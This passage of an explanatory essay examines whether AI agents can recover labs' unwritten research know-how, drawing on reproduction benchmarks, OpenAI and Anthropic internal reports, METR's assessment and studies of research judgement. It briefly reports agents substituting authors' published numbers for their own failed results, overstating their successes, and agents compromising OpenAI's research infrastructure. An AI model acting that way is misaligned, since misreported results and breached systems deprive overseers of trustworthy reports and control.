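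PaperRepro also has access to the published scores while it debugs, and it keeps editing until its results are close or it runs out of attempts. Any reader of the paper has those scores, so using them is fair, but two wrong decisions can cancel out and produce the right number. Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking experts to rate the code on criteria that included fidelity to the paper. PaperRepro's code got 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce's got 6.23.

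### Twelve routes to one number

An astronomy study shows how many defensible choices a paper can leave open. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to retrace 14 published papers from the public data to the main result. Thirteen of the papers had appeared in *Nature*. Agents running on different models went through each of these twice and listed the choices they had to make that the paper didn't settle, and a human expert reviewed their findings.

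Eleven of the thirteen papers left at least one such choice open. For example, a paper on the large-scale structure of the universe seems to give three different sizes for its set of simulations (330, 1,000 and 200) and doesn't say how many angular bins it used. Wang and colleagues warn that some of these problems may come from badly extracted text or missing supplementary files, so the true count may be lower than eleven.

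They studied the fourteenth paper, by Rix and colleagues, in more detail. It measures the spread of a population of old stars, poor in heavy elements, around the centre of the Milky Way as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or nearly 9,000 light years. The agents reproduced the qualitative finding every time but couldn't reproduce this number. The paper left them to choose among three reasonable ways of selecting the stars, and to decide whether to include the part of the sky near the galaxy's plane and whether to correct a known bias in the distances.

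That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. Wang and colleagues specified all twelve in advance and ran them without using the published figure as a target. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave about 2.70.

The distance bias shows how a small detail can matter. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes around the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A star near the centre of the galaxy, about 8 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of 0.125, and adding a correction of 0.02 reduces the calculated distance to just under 7 kiloparsecs.

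The agents read this correction in Rix and colleagues' paper but didn't realise that it applied to the later calculation until they compared the twelve results. Readers of the Moscow group's book on sapphire had a similar problem with its diagram of the thread.

This failure came from using supplied information poorly, but some information was also missing. Applying the correction rules out only six of the twelve analyses. The remaining six differ in which stars and which parts of the sky they include, and the paper is unclear about both. The selection it describes yields nearly 30,000 stars, but the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. A few lines of the original team's analysis code would presumably settle both choices. Wang and colleagues are more interested in the judgement behind the correction, such as why one constant was good enough for these stars and when it would not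 be. An experienced astronomer could probably explain that too, so it is a better example of unwritten knowledge than of knowledge that can't be put into words.

Nobody has confirmed that the original team used the analysis that gave 2.70. The twelve analyses also cover only one quantity in one paper, and the preprint leaves the model names and number of runs blank, so it's hard to say how capable the agents were.

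### When the authors supply everything

The most direct way to tell whether agents lack information or use it poorly is to give them the authors' own materials, as CORE-Bench does. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code, its data and a short guide called a README, and has to work out how to install and run everything. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that agents' accuracy on the test has saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish good agents from better ones. They have since published a corrected version, along with 19 tasks that extend it to fields such as physics and engineering. So the best agents now have little trouble rerunning working code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was already known to work, as Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues point out in *RECLAIM* (2026).

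PaperBench asks agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers from scratch without the authors' code. A grader checks their work against detailed lists of requirements that the original authors helped to write. Li and colleagues say that an agent system called DeepCode has beaten human experts on key measures in this test, but in their own comparison it had an average gap of 53%. The two tests use different papers and score agents differently. PaperBench gives credit for each part an agent gets right, while in Li and colleagues' comparison a single wrong setting can ruin a final score.

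Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark, RECLAIM, covers more of the range. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the least compute-intensive experiment that supports the main claim, and limited the computing time. An agent succeeds if it obtains that result from an experiment it ran itself. When the target is a specific number, the agent's result must fall within the margin stated by the paper's authors, or within 5% if they state none.

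The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released. Run papers come with code, data and the trained model. For Retrain papers there is no trained model, so the agent has to train one. Reimplement papers have no code, and the agent must write it from the paper. Four agents attempted each paper once, with these success rates:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
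| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

A separate AI model graded the attempts from their logs and output files, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. The agents' own reports were less reliable. They reported 128 successes, but the grader found only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and the grader found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the grader found 27.

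For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort by the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. His papers and standard of success were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but his suggest that a skilled reader can often fill in what a machine learning paper leaves out.

The most surprising failures are in the Run tier, where agents failed in 105 of 136 attempts even though Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the code, data and trained model were all available. In 24 attempts the agent ran the right procedure but got a result outside the permitted margin. In 18 it measured the wrong thing, such as a different version of the model or the wrong part of the data. For seven papers, the records themselves were confusing because the documentation or configuration file released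 with the model gives a different setting from the paper.

Other attempts failed at installation. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight installation failures in the Run tier happened because software packages had no prebuilt version for the processors in Salunkhe and colleagues' cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem with one paper and built the missing package from source. A few agents ran the experiment, got a number that missed the target, found a better number in the authors' files and reported that instead.

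The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Across all tiers, the average failed attempt used 29% of its allowance. In one Reimplement attempt, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of a paper's baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. This version scored 54.21%, while the paper reports 61.4%. The agent printed the two numbers side by side, and the gap was a clear sign of a mistake in its code. The agent still built the full method on top of this baseline, and reached 40.82% against a target of 65.9%. Such unchecked rebuilding was the most common mistake in the study, with 63 cases in 400 attempts.

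Authors' materials can also be wrong, and a careful agent can sometimes fix them. The latest code for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, loads a newer model than the one in the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed this and went back to an older release. That release crashed on five data sets with more than ten categories, so the agent found and fixed the bug. Its four main results were then within 0.002 of the published ones.

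In another case, the released code didn't apply the paper's own method, LayerNorm Scaling, a change to language models meant to make them predict text better. The code converted the name of the chosen method to lower case but then compared it with a name in capitals, so the two never matched. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the bug by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplementary files. It needed no other information because the two copies together contained the answer.

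The grader counted this attempt as a success, but an agent that left the method out might also have passed. The published error measure, for which lower is better, is 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it. The agent got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it, so its result without the method was closer to the target of 25.76. As in the astronomy study, a matching number is weak evidence that someone has recovered the right procedure.

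### How much of the gap is missing information

DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 88% of the papers without code and on 59% of those that came with all the authors' materials. If the papers were otherwise alike, supplying those materials would have prevented about a third of its failures. For all four agents together, the failure rates were 90% and 77%, so the materials would have prevented about a seventh of the failures.

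Even these shares may be too high, because the tiers contain different papers. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the 33 Reimplement experiments need 630 hours on an H100 AI chip, while the 34 Run experiments need 143. All four agents scored lower on papers that needed more computing, probably because those experiments are more complicated, so missing code may not explain the whole difference between tiers. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training. A better test would give agents the same papers with and without the code. Another benchmark, AutoExperiment, comes closer by deleting up to five functions from working code, but it covers only four papers.

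The remaining failures can't all be blamed on the agents. Some attempts followed the right procedure but missed the margin. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether these misses came from agents' mistakes, random variation, differences in hardware or errors in the papers, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand. Some releases also gave conflicting information. But a careful person with the same materials would usually avoid most of the other failures in the Run tier, such as using the wrong file or stopping before getting any result.

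For these four agents, poor use of supplied information was probably the larger part of the problem. PaperRepro's results support this, since a better procedure cut the gap from about 80% to 10% with the same model and mostly public material. The astronomy case is more evenly split, with one overlooked correction and two choices that the paper didn't settle. In both studies, most of the missing information was the kind that the original researchers' code would contain.

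An agent inside a lab has that code, so its task is closer to the Run tier than the Reimplement tier. It would still have difficulty choosing the right version, noticing conflicts and checking its own work. Some of these get easier as models improve. The two stronger agents in RECLAIM rebuilt a method without checking it in 20 of 200 attempts, and the two weaker ones did so in 43. But the stronger pair measured the wrong model or data no less often, with 21 cases against 17. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so 41% is a poor guide to what the best agents of September 2026 could do with complete materials.

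All of these agents were also repeating work that someone had already finished. Unlike a researcher training a new model, they knew that the experiment had worked at least once, and in most cases they had a published result to check their own against.

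## What AI agents do with a lab's internal records

The agents in RECLAIM had at most the files behind one finished paper. An agent inside a lab may be able to search a whole company's code, data and messages, and it usually works on questions nobody has answered yet. Labs publish little about how well these agents do this work. The most detailed public account comes from OpenAI and covers data analysis rather than model training.

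### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions about the company's own data. OpenAI's data platform holds 70,000 data sets and has more than 3,500 internal users. Employees ask questions in ordinary English, and the agent looks for the right tables, writes and runs a database query, and tries again if the result looks wrong. Research, finance and sales teams use it.

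Finding the right table is a large part of the work. One employee complained that many tables are nearly alike, and that some include logged-out users while others don't. A query on the wrong table still returns a number, so the mistake is easy to miss. A model that writes excellent queries can still make this mistake, because what it lacks is knowledge of OpenAI. The agent gets that knowledge from six layers of context, which supply different kinds of know-how:

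| Layer | What it contains | Kind of know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables, past queries | Recorded, plus what the agent can infer from old queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and their pitfalls | Unrecorded but sayable, until the experts wrote it down |
| Code | The programs that produce each table | Mostly recoverable |
| Institutional knowledge | Slack messages, Google Docs, Notion pages | Recorded |
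| Memory | Users' corrections and the agent's own discoveries | Sayable or recoverable at first, recorded once saved |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the database | Recoverable |

The third layer was especially useful. A table's description gives the names and types of its columns. The program that fills the table also shows what data the table leaves out, how often it changes and whether a user can appear in it twice. For instance, the agent can tell whether a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT products. Xu and colleagues call this lesson "Meaning Lives in Code". Nobody has to document these details, because the program can't run without them. The system also rereads the code automatically, whereas a written description stays the same until someone updates it.

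The fourth layer, the company's messages and documents, can explain things that the code doesn't. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange in which someone at OpenAI asked the agent why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent replied that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and that the system had been undercounting. An analyst who had only the table might have mistaken the dip for a real loss of customers and spent days trying to explain it.

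In their best-known illustration of memory, an employee asked how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day for the past 30 days. Without memory, the agent still hadn't finished after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds, because its memory already included which tables to use. This is one query, chosen by the people who built the feature. It shows memory saving the agent a search, which is different from supplying something that nobody had written down.

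The agent also had to learn how to select the users in a particular experiment. The correct method was to match an exact string from the experiment's gate, the setting that controls who takes part. Until the agent had this in memory, it could only guess at approximate matches. Xu and colleagues present the filter as an example of know-how that is hard to infer from the other layers, though the string was already written down at OpenAI, in the gate's definition. The agent didn't know where to look. In Cowan, David and Foray's terms, a person who corrects the agent from memory seems to be passing on craft, but the knowledge is already in a codebook that the agent hasn't consulted.

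The agent's results got worse when its builders wrote highly prescriptive prompts. Questions that look similar differ in their details, so the rigid steps led it to the wrong approach. It did better when it was given a general goal and could choose the method itself. Ryle's poor chess player had much the same problem, since he knew every maxim but applied them in the wrong positions.

These results give limited support to the view that a lab's know-how is mostly in its files. Xu and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure, and the company sells the tools they used. More importantly, a question about last month's users has a right answer, and the builders test the agent on questions for which someone has written a correct query by hand. Nobody can write in advance the correct answer to "what should we change in the next training run?"

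### What researchers still have to tell their agents

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

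The most relevant finding is that people at OpenAI began asking each other fewer questions. A researcher whose experiment won't run can post in an internal help channel or go to another team's office hours. In 2026 the number of posts in one of the main help channels fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their office hours, and one stopped holding them. Colleagues reported that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the lab's infrastructure.

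One of Owen's interviewees said this kind of work never gets into papers. If agents now solve these problems, the answers must have been in the code, logs or documents, or the agents must have been able to work them out by trying things. Before agents, it would have been natural to describe this work as know-how that you could get only from the right colleague.

The trend doesn't prove that agents' answers are as good as the experts' were. Researchers may be settling for quick workarounds, or sending the hardest questions in private messages. The infrastructure may also have become easier to use. Still, researchers have expensive experiments waiting, and they would probably go back to the office hours if the agents kept failing to help.

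Agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention.

OpenAI doesn't break down what the researchers supplied in those interventions, which matters a great deal for the tacit barrier. If a researcher types "don't use that cluster, we've promised it to another team", she is supplying know-how that can be put into words but that the agent could not have found, because it wasn't recorded. If she types "the settings you want are in last month's run", she is pointing to a record that the agent overlooked. "That gain is too big, check for a leak" may draw on years of experience. She might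 also have changed her mind about what she wanted, or just clicked a button to approve a command, in which case the agent wasn't short of know-how. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

If an agent finishes a task without intervention, that does not show that the records were enough. The researcher's original request may have included know-how that exists nowhere else in the company, such as which idea to test, which baseline to trust and what to leave alone.

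OpenAI also sorted the text that agents produced by type of research work. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably between January and August, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Planning takes few words and, according to Owen's interviewees, little dedicated time, so even a lab that handed all its planning to agents might use only a small share of its tokens for it. The small share is therefore weak evidence that agents can't plan. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence. The growth in monitoring shows that researchers use agents to watch runs, a skill that sounded rather tacit in 2024, but it doesn't show how well the agents do it.

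### A crash that came down to one flag

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a case where the missing know-how is easier to identify. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days.

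The flag was in the settings, but evidently no document said it would crash jobs after this upgrade. Apparently nobody at Anthropic knew it either, or there would have been nothing to investigate. So the connection was recoverable know-how, and Claude found it by experiment. The people who restarted Fogbank production had a similar problem with their impurity, but they couldn't rerun a chemical plant dozens of times in an afternoon.

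A crash is also well suited to changing one thing at a time, because each run quickly shows whether the job still fails. A setting that makes a large model 1% worse after three weeks of training would be much harder for an agent or a person to isolate this way.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude succeeded in its coding sessions with staff. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI used a looser standard that allowed successes with interventions, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can temporarily shift the rate, and staff may also have become better at writing requests.

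Better records probably don't explain a rise that large. Several new models came out in those six months, and each was presumably better than the last at using whatever it could read. This agrees with the reproduction experiments, in which poor use of the available material was often a bigger problem than missing material.

Claude now reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company estimated in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The code must have contained enough information to reveal those bugs, although Anthropic's engineers missed them with the same code available. Catching the other two thirds might have required knowledge from outside the code, or just a more careful reader. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, so the estimate doesn't show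 how well it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

In another case, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Fixing other people's bugs is slow because it is hard to hold so much unfamiliar code in your head. Some of the whole-system knowledge that Thane Ruthenis credited to senior researchers may come from having time to read everything, which an agent can do in an afternoon.

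Claude can also learn things by experiment that no record contains. With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small model, without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic wouldn't get the same speed-ups on its real training runs. But Claude needed only a clear score and repeated attempts to achieve them, without a mentor or an archive.

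The same article says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, though in one test it increasingly suggested better next steps than researchers who had just taken a wrong turn.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These accounts all come from companies describing their own work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave some internal access to METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

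*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The team ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other causes were more important at first. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

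Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. So the agents were doing the implementation, which takes a great deal of know-how about Anthropic's own code, while people still came up with many of the ideas.

METR's assessment doesn't separate the effect of reading internal records from the effect of having a stronger model. Its main finding is also limited to how fast models improve on tasks with clear answers. The research behind those improvements included many decisions without clear answers, and people may have made nearly all of them. So the finding doesn't rule out that a small amount of strictly tacit know-how is still essential.

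Later that month, METR published results on more open-ended work. It had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. A serious barrier from tacit knowledge would be such a bottleneck, so the finding counts against there being one. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and readers can't tell whether METR looked for a tacit knowledge barrier.

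METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, a few pages of text and figures, written by outsiders after 11 weeks, contained know-how that a rival could use, so this know-how was secret but not tacit. Anthropic may have exaggerated how sensitive the evidence was, as companies tend to do, especially since it was about to sell shares to the public.

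In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If the growth of training runs hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and she estimates two to three times as fast.

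Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × C),

where L is research labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If C follows its old path, doubling the rate takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal Slack polls where they voted with emoji. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, which seems right.

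If work that AI can't help with used to take a share s of researchers' time, AI can speed them up by at most a factor of 1/s, even if everything else becomes instantaneous (Amdahl's law). A tenfold speed-up therefore means that s is at most 10%. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Newman had expected tacit knowledge to obstruct a speed-up of this size, but if Cotra is right, it didn't.

Her estimate depends on a simple formula and on an assessment whose best evidence isn't public. It also measures how much time work takes, not how important it is. For example, choosing the right experiment might take an hour a week and still determine whether the other 39 hours were of any use.

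### Old pages, locked files and missed notes

Access to internal records can also do harm. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times reporting that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One of them locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. Amazon says one of the recent incidents, which it doesn't identify, involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

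The role of AI in the outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw an internal document that had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It blamed the wiki incident on a user's error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Amazon had an interest in blaming an old page and an engineer rather than its AI tools, but Amazon itself provided the unflattering detail about the wiki.

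This example comes from Amazon's shop, not an AI lab, but every large organisation has outdated pages like it. The page recorded real know-how until the system changed. A veteran might have known to ignore it. It's easy to write down which pages to ignore, but people seldom do, because by the time a page needs an "out of date" note, everyone has stopped reading it.

When OpenAI's data agent has missing or stale information about a table, it can query the live database. An agent working on training code could similarly read the current settings or run a small test before acting on a wiki page. This works for facts about a system's current state, but not for a page that gives an outdated reason for a decision, because there is no live system to check a reason against.

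Conflicting records are harder to deal with than old pages because the newest record isn't always the one that applies, as with Marin's leaked test questions.

An agent may also be unable to open the record it needs. The data agent has the same permissions as the employee using it. If she can't open a table, the agent either reports this or uses a different table that she can open. Using a different table is risky in a company with many nearly identical ones. Permissions also prevent an agent from combining two facts that belong to different teams, which a senior manager who talks to both teams might do.

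Labs have good reasons to keep such limits, and sometimes to tighten them. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with many more restrictions. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents also lost access to documents, but a careful lab would worry most about the agents best able to use its records.

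Even with permission, an agent has to find the right note among millions, and the data agent can't read them all for each question. Every day, software turns its notes on the tables into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent then fetches the notes whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well if someone asks about image generation and a note describes the image generation table.

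Search works less well when the answer doesn't resemble the question. Suppose a researcher asks why a new model is bad at arithmetic. The cause is a change in how the software splits long numbers into tokens, and the only record is a message that reads "switched to the new tokenizer, all tests pass". The message doesn't mention arithmetic, so the search software won't link it to the question by itself. A good agent might think of the tokenizer and search for it, as a good engineer would.

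Agents also never ask some questions, such as whether there was an agreement about the unused test set. Giving them more to read does not fix this and can cause other problems. PaperRepro did worse when it kept too many papers, and Xu and colleagues had to remove some of the data agent's tools because overlapping tools confused it.

When the records fail, the agent could ask someone. The data agent asks its user to clarify vague questions, and if she doesn't answer, it makes an assumption, such as that she means the last seven or 30 days. Asking other people is more awkward. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many employees connect ChatGPT to Slack, but their colleagues really dislike it when someone's ChatGPT contacts them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked (reposted in Willison 2026). This dislike may keep agents from getting know-how that staff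 could state in a sentence.

### Fewer explanations, more transcripts

When somebody answers a question in a help channel, the answer stays there for others to find. When people post fewer questions, fewer answers are saved. Some of those answers could have included things that only a colleague knew, such as that a group of machines has been unreliable since the last repair. An agent can add what it works out, but it can't contribute a memory of something that left no trace. One Anthropic employee, quoted in Anthropic's article, described the old exchanges as "a gift economy of small favors" and regretted losing the human contact.

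At office hours, by contrast, people talk and usually nobody takes notes. When a researcher takes the same problem to an agent, the transcript preserves the question, the failed attempts, the error messages and the fix. So ending office hours may have improved that team's written record, while the help channel going quiet made the record worse.

Agents still need correction, and each time a researcher corrects one, she types out information that it lacked or didn't use. Before agents, she might never have written this down. The data agent offers to save each correction, either for one user or for everyone, and people can edit what it saves. A lab that did this for its training work would slowly record know-how that people can put into words but haven't written down, without asking anyone to write documentation. It would also learn what information its agents had been missing.

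A pile of transcripts isn't the same as a useful record, however. With three days of agent work for each day of human work, no person will read most of it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, argue that agents have become good at discovering things and at using what they are told, and that the step in between is the bottleneck. Someone or something has to turn a long log into a statement that another agent can rely on. They represent such a statement as

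κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ),

where c is the content, f is the form it is stored in, C is the set of conditions under which it holds, π is where it came from and ρ is its status, including how confident anyone should be and whether it is an observation or a guess. In practice, they say, people often leave out the conditions and the source.

Marin's note on a supposed floor for the learning rate gave only a number. If it had also included "seen in one 8-billion-parameter model, cause unknown", a later reader would have been less likely to treat the floor as a law. Amazon's wiki page would also have benefited from a statement of when it applied.

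Gao and colleagues propose a research programme and report no experiment. They acknowledge that a strong enough agent might match their approach by going back to the raw logs whenever it has a question, and they propose testing this. If the raw logs are enough, labs need only keep all their records, which they can start doing before anyone knows how to use them.

As agents do more of the work, the staff will know less about it. Another Anthropic employee in the company's article described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Such a person can't explain the code to a colleague, in a chat message or at office hours, because an agent wrote it and she only approved it. She too would have to consult the agent's transcript, which may be the only full account of that part of the lab's know-how.

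## Whether research judgement can be learned from records of past decisions

An employee who only approves an agent's code may not know how it works, but she probably still chose what the agent should work on. Such choices take research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions to pursue, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It is the strongest candidate for strictly tacit know-how, because good researchers use it every day but have trouble explaining it. A lab's records probably don't contain an explanation either, but they include many decisions and their outcomes, and a machine might be able to learn from those.

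### Polanyi's paradox

Polanyi remarked that we can know more than we can tell. In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the limit this places on automation. Traditionally, a programmer had to spell out every step of a task before a computer could do it. So computers took over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, while people kept the work that depends on skills they can't spell out, such as persuading a customer or cleaning a cluttered room. Autor used this to explain why employment had grown in high-paid and low-paid jobs but shrunk in middle-paid ones.

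A program can learn from examples a skill that people can't put into words. To build a program that recognises cats, engineers collect many photographs that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its answers match the labels. Nobody has to explain what makes a cat look like a cat. Strong Go players often can't say why a move feels right, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

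So a machine can sometimes learn what an expert can't state, but in both cases the engineers had plenty of examples and a way to score each attempt. An image program scores well by agreeing with the people who labelled the photographs, while a Go program scores well by winning, even with moves no expert would have played. Likewise, a program trained to agree with researchers will tend to copy their mistakes. One trained on the results of their decisions could do better than they do, but only if someone can tell what each decision led to.

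### Enough decisions, with outcomes to score

*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) sets three conditions for scoring a research decision: it can be put as a question about the current state of the project, the answer takes a fixed form, such as a choice between options, and there is a defensible right answer. The paper lists 24 types of research decision, from assessing evidence to setting strategy, and its test covers ten of them.

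The right answer is hard to define when the question is whether an idea is any good. *TastyBench* used the speed at which a paper gathered citations, a measure its own authors suspect is flawed. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used the soundness scores that reviewers had given to papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. This gave them 1,099 scored proposals, but the scores only record what the reviewers thought. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

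A lab can often use results instead of opinions, at least for small decisions. The entries in this table are rough guesses.

| Decision | How often a lab makes it | Wait for the result | Does anyone try the rejected option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check next when debugging | Many times a day | Minutes or hours | Often, if the first check fails |
| Which small experiment to run | Many times a week | About a day | Often |
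| Which small results to rely on in a large run | Perhaps dozens of times a year | Weeks or months | Rarely at full size |
| Which research direction to back | A few times a year | Months or years | Only if a rival does |

Large runs meet the conditions badly. Suppose a model picks the better of two options 60% of the time, and the lab wants to know whether it is better than a coin. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of scored decisions needed is about

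n ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.1² ≈ 194.

A lab that made four large runs a year, with ten comparable decisions in each, would need almost five years to collect that many. By then the oldest decisions would concern obsolete models. Training a model to make such decisions well would probably take many more examples than testing it. The results are also hard to attribute to individual decisions, because a large run combines many changes and the lab seldom repeats a run with one change reversed.

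People also have few large runs to learn from. Even a senior researcher may have seen only a few dozen, so her knowledge of them must come from those runs, small experiments and theory. Either people can learn this kind of judgement from very little data, or their judgement about large runs is worse than they think. Without a good way to score the decisions, a lab can't easily tell which is true.

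One advantage of studying AI agents is that a lab can return an agent to the same decision and make it choose differently. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) builds a test from pairs of attempts at a task that start identically and then take different next steps. An automatic grader scores how each attempt ended. The model under test sees only the shared beginning and the two next steps, and must choose the better one. Filters check whether another model can pick the better step without any context, which would make the question too easy. They also check whether the full continuations show which step was better.

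Nobody can afford to repeat an entire frontier run to compare different decisions, but teams do repeat parts of one. The Marin team, for example, tried one repair after another on saved copies of its unstable model and recorded how each one turned out. A lab's small experiments could supply far more such comparisons. It is still unclear whether a model that learned from them would also choose well at full scale, where some results from small experiments stop holding.

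### Rules that experts follow but don't state

A program that learns from examples may be no better at explaining its decisions than the expert was. But a language model can also read the examples and try to write down the rules behind them. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with maths tutoring (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026).

Cho and colleagues used a collection of 700 real conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades of school. Each ends with a mistake by the child, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. The researchers who compiled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide, so Cho and colleagues could compare what experts said about their thinking with what a model inferred from experts' replies.

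GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, read 320 of the conversations, as many as it could take in at once. It then wrote its own guide to how expert teachers think. One version had eight steps, starting with acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. GPT-4o then used the different guides to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. It also graded the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded.

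Compared with no guide, the experts' own guide raised the average grade by 0.47 points, and the guide based on the conversations raised it by 0.72. A guide that GPT-4o wrote from general knowledge, without seeing any conversations, raised it by 0.43. So the guide based on the experts' replies helped more than either the one written from general knowledge or the one the experts wrote themselves.

Cho and colleagues also tested the guides with 456 people who had no experience of maths tutoring, each of whom replied to five mistakes. Participants with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the experts' guide scored 0.43 below. Those with the guide based on conversations scored about the same as the experts, though with a wide margin of error.

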